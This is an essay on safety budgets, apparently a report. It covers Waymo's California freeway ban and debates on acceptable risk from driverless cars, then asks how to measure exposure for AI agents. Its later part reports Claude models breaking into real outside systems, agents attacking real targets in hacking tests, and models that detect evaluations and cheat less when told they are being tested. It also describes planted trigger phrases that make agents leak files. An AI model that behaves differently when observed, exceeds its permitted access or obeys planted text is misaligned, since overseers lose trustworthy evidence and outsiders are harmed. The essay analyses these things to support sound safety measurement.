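On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and that an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later.

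*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the robotaxis had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The DMV also stressed that the entries happened after earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, recalled its software in June and resumed the rides in late July.

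The incident rate may have been falling. In the spring, 13 cars entered freeway construction zones in 38 days. At that rate, about 34 would have done so in the roughly 100 days between the return to the freeways and 5 November. If the three near Burlingame were the only ones, the fix had cut these entries by about 90%. But those three cars failed in the same way at one closure, which showed that the fault was still there. A test that assumes independent events should count this common-cause failure once, even though it endangered workers three times.

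California's rules set no threshold for an imminent hazard, in events or in miles, but they let the DMV respond in proportion to the problem. It can cut the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a test driver. San Francisco's transport agency, police department and fire department had welcomed such powers for problems that may not justify a suspension (SFMTA, 2025). In this case, the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's operating domain, and the company's service on surface streets continued. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the California ban was still in force on 25 November.

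### When one event should outweigh a good rate

In all three cases, the regulators acted because of what had gone wrong or what they had not been told, although there were too few incidents to trigger a statistical rule. This can look like an overreaction to vivid events. Investigators can find the cause of almost any robotaxi crash because the car records so much, but nobody examines most human drivers' mistakes as closely. A regulator that paused a fleet for every fault it understood would keep people in more dangerous human-driven cars.

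A fairer test is to estimate how much harm the fault would do before a fix is ready and compare that with the budget. When Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fault would therefore add serious crashes equal to between 5% and 47% of the human benchmark rate. At the low end, a fleet with a good record could keep driving with the fault for a few weeks. At the high end, the fault would use almost half of an allowance set at the human rate.

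Such an estimate should override the overall rate when the record includes little exposure to the conditions that trigger the fault. For example, Waymo's good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeway closures. The relevant exposure is the number of closures its cars have encountered, which may be small. The case for pausing is stronger if every copy shares the fault and use is growing, as with the 737 MAX after its first crash. It is also stronger if the fault recurs after the company has announced a fix, because that casts doubt on its methods for finding and testing repairs.

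A pause can also cause harm, so a narrow pause needs less evidence than a complete one. Taking Waymo off city streets as well would have moved passengers into human-driven cars, which have far more injury crashes per mile, and would have made the construction zones no safer than the freeway ban already did.

### What should lift a pause

Under California's rules, a company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the fault, and the department must lift it once satisfied. A company can request a hearing within five days of an immediate restriction, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in place during this process. For the freeways, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. It has not published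 a timetable or the number of encounters that would be enough.

Replaying the Burlingame closure in simulation is a necessary check, but engineers could pass it by fixing only that layout. Closures they had not used to design the repair would be better evidence. If the old software failed at one closure in 500, then by the rule of three the new software must handle 1,500 different closures without a failure to show that it is better. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to Potter, so it can gather this evidence while a person is ready to intervene.

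A short period without entries is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. At the spring rate of 13 entries in 38 days, a fix that did nothing would almost certainly be followed by another entry within two weeks. But a fix that removed 90% of the problem would have a 62% chance of producing no entries in that time. Ruling out such a partial fix with 95% confidence would take about three months without an entry at the same driving volume. Waymo had been back on the freeways for roughly that long when the three cars entered the closure.

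A pause can also end without a fix. The pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine ended with the clotting risk still present, because the authorities had learned roughly how common it was, who was most at risk and how to treat it, and had decided that the benefit was still larger. A pause can end this way only when the remaining harm fits the budget and the people exposed can be warned. A label would not warn bystanders, such as a construction worker on a closed freeway.

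After either kind of restart, the company has to decide what to do with the old count. A software fix justifies a new test, since the earlier events belong to a different version. But Wald's boundary for a doubled rate never requires a pause before the fifth event, so a company that restarted the test after every update could have four serious events after each one without ever having to pause. One safeguard is to keep a separate tally for each type of failure across versions, and to pause at the first recurrence of any serious failure that the company has declared fixed.

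## Should a young technology be allowed more harm or less?

Every stopping boundary compares the harm so far with an allowed rate, which someone has to choose. Regulators can hold a young technology to the incumbent's record, require it to be much safer, or accept more harm for a while in the hope of saving lives later. All three positions have defenders in the debate about driverless cars. For human drivers, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is a convenient round figure, slightly above the current American rate.

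### Stricter at first

Philip Koopman argues that before companies deploy driverless cars at scale, they should aim for cars at least ten, and perhaps a hundred, times safer than human drivers. Engineers often make a well-understood structure twice as strong as it needs to be, and they know far less about a new driving system. A company that expects its cars to be a hundred times safer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still have cars ten times safer. The rest of the margin covers public reactions. People want a car that drives better than they believe they drive themselves, journalists give robotaxi crashes extra attention, and a court may treat one crash as a defect in the whole fleet.

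The right margin depends on how uncertain the company's estimate is. Suppose there is 95% confidence that the estimate is within a factor of ten of the true value, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Company's best estimate | Chance that the fleet is worse than people | Average death rate, relative to people | Chance of a death in the first 100 million miles, if the estimate is right |
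|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as people | 50% | 2 times | 70% |
| Twice as safe | 28% | the same | 45% |
| Ten times as safe | 2.5% | one-fifth | 11% |
| A hundred times as safe | under 0.01% | one-fiftieth | 1% |

In the top row, the average is twice the human rate because underestimating the risk raises the average more than overestimating it by the same factor lowers it. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, the fleet causes nine more deaths for each one expected, but if it is a tenth of the estimate, the fleet causes only 0.9 fewer. A margin of two brings the expected deaths down to the human level, and a margin of ten makes it unlikely that the fleet is worse than people. A margin of a hundred is hard to justify by this uncertainty alone, but it protects a company from an unlucky early crash.

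An early deployment's record could not confirm a hundredfold margin, because that would take tens of billions of miles without a death. Koopman's figure is what the design team should expect to achieve, so the evidence for it has to come from engineering.

The public may also demand a safety margin. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites research by Liu, Yang and Xu, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. But people keep dying in ordinary traffic while a company works towards its margin.

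### No worse than the incumbent

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) would license automated driving systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers now call this standard positive risk balance. If a system meets it, the commission accepts the risks that technology can't yet remove, and adds that introducing a safer system may even be an ethical duty.

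Positive risk balance has become the usual starting point. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the commission's recommendations have shaped work on the international standard ISO 5083. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* finds that the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles both use human driving as their baseline. Only the EU rules tie the comparison to the system's operating domain. Koopman and Wagner also assume positive risk balance as the goal of their positive trust balance.

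The commission's word "promises" does not specify how sure a regulator must be. If a best estimate is enough, a fleet that just passes has an even chance of being worse than human drivers. If the regulator wants 95% confidence from the driving record, the fleet must first drive hundreds of millions of miles, which it needs the regulator's permission to do.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the safety margin. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also warn of a "risk subsidy." Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer might drive worse than a person would in the same car, and the better brakes would hide it. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis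 by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

The fair comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to switch on the feature needs to compare it with human drivers' safety record in the same car. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to know what they would replace, which may be old cars or may be buses, which are much safer than cars. More travel can also cancel the safety benefit. If robotaxis had 20% fewer deaths per mile but led people to travel 30% further, total deaths would rise by 4%.

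### Looser at first

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, compares selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. So the policy is looser only in comparison with waiting, since even the earliest cars are assumed to be somewhat safer than people. The study found no conditions in which waiting saved more lives in the long run. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios:

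| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with people | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Year in which cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year in which they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that, over 15 years, the early launch saved more lives in nearly all conditions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model calculates results from the user's assumptions about improvement and adoption, so these results are not forecasts. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It stated that neither he nor these companies influenced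 the research.

Little of the benefit comes from the first self-driving cars being 10% safer than human drivers. If they did 1% of American driving, or about 32 billion miles a year, they would prevent 38 of the 384 deaths that people would have caused over that distance. Nearly all the lives saved come later, when the cars are much safer and far more common. But at that 1% share, a car 10% worse than people would cause only 38 more deaths a year, so the same reasoning could justify selling it too, if doing so brought the later benefits sooner.

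Brad Templeton's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, an essay from around the start of 2019, takes this reasoning much further. A car 80 times as deadly as human drivers would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles. A mature car might have one death in 500 million miles. Once such cars replace a trillion miles of human driving a year, they would save more than 10,000 American lives a year, so a year's delay leads to far more deaths than even a very dangerous test programme.

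The sum looks just as lopsided for a fleet that is only twice as deadly as people:

- extra deaths in 100 million miles = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2
- deaths prevented by arriving a year earlier = 12,000 − 2,000 = 10,000

If the extra risk brought the mature technology forward by about an hour, the lives saved would offset the 1.2 extra deaths. Templeton still recommends "aggressive development with reasonable prudence" rather than such recklessness. This includes using safety drivers wherever money can reduce the risk without slowing progress.

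#### Does deployment produce the learning?

Allowing extra deaths speeds up the technology only if engineers learn something from the risky miles that they couldn't learn as quickly in a safer way. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve rapidly without widespread use. Waymo's record is evidence against that, because its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. However, this comparison covers injuries on city streets, while their RAND study concerned deaths and cars that anyone could buy. Waymo also took many years to reach this point, and it might have taken fewer under a looser policy.

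Templeton expects each improvement to take more driving than the last, with perhaps 100,000 miles for a fairly competent car, a million for the next improvement and ten million for the one after. If so, a company learns the most per mile early on and can get much of the benefit from a small fleet. Templeton also thinks safety drivers probably speed up development, because they record the car's mistakes. A company that asks to remove them early should have to explain what it will learn from the extra risk.

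#### Do the fixes work?

Aviation offers some support for allowing a young technology a higher rate of harm. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) uses Airbus data to show that each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than older ones, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. So few of the new aircraft were flying at first that they hardly affected the total accident rate. This is good evidence that a technology can start out worse and end up better, but regulators had not set a looser limit for the new aircraft. Airlines and investigators also examined accidents thoroughly and corrected the problems they found.

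Repairs to driving software are less dependable, as Waymo's incomplete fix for freeway construction zones showed. Templeton acknowledges that fixing software often breaks it in unexpected ways, and that if nobody ever builds a car that drives more safely than people do, every death along the way will have been for nothing.

#### Could a scandal delay everything?

Groves warned that early deaths might put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years" (Consumer Watchdog, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). A risk like that can reverse the result of the calculation. In its first 100 million miles, a fleet as safe as people has a 70% chance of at least one death, and a fleet twice as deadly has a 91% chance. Suppose that if anyone dies in that period, there is a one-in-four chance of a 20-year freeze. Doubling the death rate then adds an expected delay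 of about a year, which cancels the year gained. On the same assumption, it would be worth waiting almost three years for a fleet ten times safer than people instead of deploying one that is only as safe.

So far, scandals have mostly hurt the company responsible. Uber suspended its testing after the 2018 death in Tempe, and Cruise closed after a crash led to the loss of its permits. Yet *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. A one-in-four chance of a 20-year freeze therefore looks too high, although neither crash happened when robotaxis were common enough to affect most people. Kalra herself thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because of the risk of a backlash.

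### A looser limit that tightens with use

Kalra compared early automated cars with new human drivers, who need to be on the road to improve. Koopman replies that young drivers are a small share of traffic and mature within a few years, but that the roads could become much more dangerous if every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old. Koopman adds in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that this could happen without any specific defect that would justify a recall.

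The obvious response is to let the allowance shrink as the technology's share of traffic grows. Junietz and colleagues work this out for German motorways. They measure how much the yearly death rate scatters around its long-term trend, which comes to about 23 deaths a year. Automated cars may add that many at the start, but must save three times as many once they do all the driving. If μ is their share of traffic, f the human death rate and σ the scatter in that rate, the limit is

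allowed death rate = f + σ × (1 − μ)/μ − 3σ

Self-driving cars could have about seven times the death rate of human drivers when they make up 1% of traffic, and 1.4 times at 10%. They would have to match human drivers at 25% and be nearly a fifth safer at 100%. The high initial rate is possible because the total number of extra deaths stays roughly fixed. Junietz and colleagues also set a limit for the people inside the cars, which works out at about 1.4 times the human rate. This limit is the stricter of the two until the cars reach roughly 10% of traffic.

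The weak point is the choice of 23 deaths. They would be hard to notice in national statistics, but they may still be unacceptable to the people at risk, some of whom would never use the cars.

### Who bears the harm

The case for early use rests on the total number of deaths, with every life counted equally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) objects that society may reject a lower total if, for example, more cyclists die. Koopman and Widen develop this into several objections to judging a technology by net harm.

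#### Risk moved onto others

Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. Traffic crashes killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so total road deaths would fall from roughly 40,000 a year to about 22,600. But the risk would shift from people who can afford a robotaxi to people who can't.

It is harder to show that such a shift has occurred. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. Without the number of emergency calls and robotaxi miles there, the count isn't evidence that residents faced an unusual risk per encounter, though they may still have borne more of the total risk.

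Defenders of early use can reply that pedestrians also benefit when safer cars replace human drivers, and Templeton expects many of the people saved later to be pedestrians and cyclists. That reply works only if the risk to people outside the car falls. A budget can require this by capping that risk separately, but a separate cap takes longer to verify. At the 2022 pedestrian death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, so early checks would have to rely on pedestrian injuries.

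#### Negligence behind a good average

Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They argue that if a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone, its fleet's low death rate is no defence, just as a long clean record doesn't excuse a drunk driver. They want such behaviour by robotaxis to be extremely rare, and the manufacturer to answer for it as a human driver would.

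The average still matters to a regulator deciding whether the public would be safer without the fleet, even though a court must decide who should answer for one death. If removing the fleet would not make the public safer, the regulator can let it continue while requiring the company to pay for the harm and correct the behaviour. A company that deliberately programs its cars to break traffic rules has a much weaker defence, because it could stop at once.

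#### Lack of consent

Pedestrians, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part in the testing of self-driving cars. Koopman and Widen add that deploying immature cars transfers risk from future road users to present ones. People killed in the early years can't share in any later benefit, which may never come.

Templeton replies that the moral question should be how much risk a company imposes on each person. Everyone who drives already puts strangers at risk without asking them, and the people who die while a safer technology waits for approval haven't consented either. But a small total can be a large risk for a few people. If the 1.2 extra deaths in 100 million miles all occurred among bystanders within a year in a city of one million, each resident's risk of dying would rise by 1.2 in a million. That is about 1% of an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, but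 nearly five times the limit that Junietz and colleagues suggest for new risks to people who don't use the cars. In a region of five million, the same number of deaths would keep the added risk just within that limit.

Comparing harms also leaves out who suffers them. Templeton suggests making companies more liable for harm to bystanders than for harm to willing passengers. A company that gains from early deployment would then pay for more of the resulting harm, though bystanders still wouldn't have consented to the risk.

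### The terms each position implies

For deaths, the positions lead to these budgets:

| Position | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles | Other terms the budget needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter at first, with a margin of ten | 0.12 | Strong engineering evidence before launch, and an investigation after any death |
| No worse than the incumbent | 1.2 | A stated level of confidence, and a baseline for the same roads and comparable vehicles |
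| Looser at first, at twice the human rate | 2.4 | A fixed limit on total miles, a date when the cap tightens, and evidence that the company is learning from the extra risk |

To meet Koopman and Widen's objections, any of these would also need a separate cap on risk to people outside the car and a rule that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. Koopman would make companies meet each such requirement separately, so that a safer ride for passengers couldn't offset more danger to pedestrians. Once a company meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold its cars back until they are perfect.

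In the first 100 million miles, the strictest and loosest caps in the table differ by about two deaths. Over a year of all American driving, they would differ by about 73,000. The incumbent's rate, with a margin for uncertainty, therefore seems the best default cap on expected harm, and a looser cap is defensible only while total use is small. A company that needs more experience can often ask for more miles with a safety driver instead of a higher death rate.

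## What counts as exposure for an AI agent?

Driverless cars are easy to compare with human drivers because exposure for both can be measured in miles. AI agents have no such natural unit. A company could count an agent's users, conversations, tasks, hours of unsupervised work, irreversible actions or tool calls (single uses of a software tool, such as opening a file or sending an email).

The choice of what counts as exposure can greatly change a harm rate. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The instructions in these tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in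 which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts.

A fourth incident came to light in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the earlier rate. But the 141,000 are a much better denominator than the 481 million, because Claude could not have broken into an outside system without internet access, and an automatic filter found signs of access, such as web addresses, in only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts.

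### Choosing a unit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call from its context. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result before they use it.

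Anthropic did not measure how many of these calls did harm. If none did, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 3 per million calls. Only about 8,000 of the calls were irreversible, so the bound for those would be about 1 in 2,700. If 27% of the irreversible calls had no person involved, the same share as for calls in general, the bound for those would be about 1 in 720.

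Tool calls are easy to log, but their number depends on how engineers build the agent. An agent that reads a file in ten parts makes ten calls where another makes one, so its harm rate per call is lower even if it does just as much harm. The number of hours a task takes depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If harm per task stayed the same, the faster version would do 2.5 times as much harm per hour.

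Measuring exposure by users counts someone who tries an agent once the same as a business that runs it all day. Counting conversations has a similar problem, because a conversation can contain one action or several hundred. Tasks also vary in size, but each is a piece of work that a customer wants done and a person would otherwise do. However, the model's developer often can't count tasks. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so the business that runs the agent would have to count them.

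An invented example shows how much the unit of exposure matters. Suppose an agent does a million office tasks for 1,000 customers and makes 40 serious mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, each for a different customer. Each task takes it three minutes and 20 tool calls, and 0.8% of the calls are irreversible. Human staff doing the same tasks would have made 50 such mistakes, spent half an hour on each task, and taken 250,000 irreversible actions in total.

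| Unit | Agent: one mistake per | Staff: one mistake per | Agent's rate compared with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 500,000 calls | no equivalent | unknown |
| Task | 25,000 tasks | 20,000 tasks | 20% lower |
| Customer | 25 customers | 20 customers | 20% lower |
| Irreversible action | 4,000 actions | 5,000 actions | 25% higher |
| Hour of work | 1,250 hours | 10,000 hours | 8 times as high |

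Risk per task is the fairest measure for deciding whether a person or an agent should do the work, because it compares them on the same amount of work. Risk per hour mostly makes an agent look worse for being fast, since it completes more tasks in that hour. The hourly rate still matters for detection lag, because a fast agent can do more damage before anyone notices a fault.

The rate per irreversible action shows why expanding the agent's work could lead to more mistakes. The agent makes fewer mistakes per task than the staff only because it takes fewer irreversible actions. If the company gave it work that required as many irreversible actions as the staff take, and every mistake came from such an action, the agent would make about 63 mistakes per million tasks. A company should therefore count both tasks and the irreversible actions they contain.

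Irreversibility is an imperfect guide to severity. A routine email and the deletion of a customer's only backup each count as one irreversible action. A faulty software update is easy to reverse, but it can do harm for hours before anyone reverses it.

### Why a million runs are not a million trials

The rule of three requires tasks to be independent, but tasks from one customer usually aren't, because they share the same instructions, files and permissions. If a customer has set up the agent badly, many of that customer's tasks may go wrong.

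Suppose each customer runs m tasks. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If the outcome of one task has variance v, the number of failures for one customer has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent tasks would have a variance of mv. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so n tasks carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

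effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a million tasks from 1,000 customers, 1,000 tasks each, and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000,000/10.99, or about 91,000.

| Correlation within a customer | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
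| 0.1 | 9,900 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |

A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise, for example if the agent fails in 1% of tasks for a few customers with a faulty setup and never fails for anyone else. A customer with the fault would almost certainly have at least one failure in 1,000 tasks, so a clean record would show that none of the 1,000 customers has it. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of future customers could still have it, which would mean up to 3 failures in 100,000 tasks. Applying the rule to an effective sample of 91,000 gives almost the same limit, 3.3 in 100,000. With a million independent tasks, the limit would have been 0.3 in 100,000.

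More tasks from the same customers soon add almost no evidence. Ten million tasks from these 1,000 customers would count as only 99,000, and no number of tasks could raise the total above 100,000. Ten million tasks from 10,000 customers would count as 910,000. A company that wants strong evidence about its agent therefore needs varied customers more than heavy use.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, and a company can't estimate it from a record with no failures. The company could measure how strongly minor mistakes cluster by customer, though serious ones may cluster differently. Even repeated runs of the same prompt may not be independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats such runs as independent for simplicity but warns that shared server conditions could make the resulting margins of error too narrow.

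#### Shared faults and repeated attacks

Results from different customers are also correlated, because the customers use copies of the same model. If every pair of tasks among the million had a correlation of 0.0001, the effective sample size would be about 9,900. Copies of a model are likely to misread the same instruction in the same way, whereas one clerk's misunderstanding seldom spreads to a thousand others. If an update triggers such a common-cause failure, a million clean tasks completed before the update provide no evidence about it.

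Attackers create this kind of dependence on purpose. Suppose an unusual phrase makes an agent send out private files, and the phrase comes up by chance in one task in a million. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it on web pages that agents read. If the phrase then appears in 0.1% of the next million tasks, the agent will leak files 1,000 times instead of once.

Attackers can also keep trying, and Broadwater cites evidence that models often refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about attacks, so a company should record attempted attacks as a separate kind of exposure.

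### What does a failed attempt erase?

An agent can also make repeated attempts on its own. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts a record of the agent failing tests can justify. The agent is tested on dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources for itself, so success is the harmful event. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it gets past. A "clean sheet" is a record in which it never does.

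The calculation uses tests by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two of Google's early Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Suppose the chance of success, p, is the same at every milestone. The highest value still compatible with 40 failures at 97.5% confidence is

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p ≈ 8.8%

How many attempts could such an agent make in real use before its chance of completing the task exceeded 1%? An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so

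chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough to complete the task. With an 8.8% chance at each milestone, it has a 0.8% chance of finishing in 10 attempts and a 1.2% chance in 11, so the limit is only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, it would be more than 99.9% likely to finish.

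Many agents seem to keep most of their progress when a step fails. They save files and notes, and a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. Covering long use then requires far more testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that evaluators who want to justify a million attempts with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none.

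Even the limit of 10 assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Hidden causes can break this assumption. Suppose a weakness in the surrounding software makes every attempt succeed in 8.8% of deployments, and every attempt fails in the rest. The agent would then have an 8.8% chance of completing the task in just four attempts. The limit can also fail if the agent learns from its attempts or finds a route that avoids the milestones.

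### Do test runs count as exposure?

Some test runs put real people at risk, so they count as exposure in the strict sense. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs.

Pooling the models hides a large difference between them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes such actions to Claude Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs (21%), which leaves 1 in 79 for the other models. None of these rates applies directly to a released product with its filters on.

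Most tests are simulations, which can stand in for real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models often suspect that they are in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated research jobs at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first.

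UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by a later set of models in 297 scenarios. But every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, and the institute advises caution about the results.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in December, found that many properties that help people monitor agents are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't show how much suspicion has grown since the earlier models.

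An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a risk budget only if it changes the agent's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one test stating that the test measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and its author calls the findings tentative, but if behaviour differed that much between tests and deployment, a harm rate estimated from tests would be nearly five times too low.

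cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses broader evidence from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, they linked such signs to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

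Harm in a test should count even if the model thought nobody real was involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the hacking incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that makes this mistake in a test could make it in real use too.

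Clean test runs deserve less weight because the agent may suspect it is being tested. Suppose an agent does no harm in 1,000 runs but considers whether it is being tested in 960 of them. If an assessor counts only the other 40, the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 0.3% to about 7%. That may be too strict, because the agent may be just as suspicious in real use, or too lenient, because it can suspect a test without mentioning it.

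How easily a model can recognise a simulation depends on the task. Souly and colleagues also rebuilt ordinary coding jobs as simulations and asked models to tell them from real ones. The best model was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Tests like these can reasonably count as close to exposure, at least for models that can't tell the difference. Simulated opportunities for sabotage are easier to recognise, so a clean record on them is weaker evidence.

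### What is the human baseline?

Police reports give researchers a human crash rate to compare with that of driverless cars. Police don't record office mistakes, such as a clerk emailing the wrong customer or a programmer deleting the wrong file, so a company that wants a human baseline for its agent will often have to measure how often its own staff make them. Anthropic's study of tool calls doesn't provide a baseline because it didn't measure the harm from the calls or how often people make the same mistakes.

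People correct many of their mistakes before anyone notices, while software can log everything an agent does. A fair comparison would count only mistakes that reach a customer or that someone else has to fix. Whoever judges their severity shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did the work.

The company also has to decide what it is comparing. If a person approves an agent's actions, the agent's record reflects the work of both, and may not hold once the person is less involved. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped supervising it. If nobody would have done a task without the agent, there is no human harm rate to compare it with, and the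 company has to weigh all the harm against the benefit of getting the task done.

Companies can make a better comparison than robotaxi operators can, because they can randomly assign incoming tasks to staff or to the agent. Measuring the staff's error rate is the slow part. If staff make a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 mistakes, by the formula RAND used for road deaths, and therefore 96,000 tasks. At half an hour each, those tasks would take one employee roughly 25 years, or a hundred employees three months. If mistakes were as rare as in the invented example, one in 20,000 tasks, a hundred employees would need about five years.

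## What would a budget for an AI agent rollout contain?

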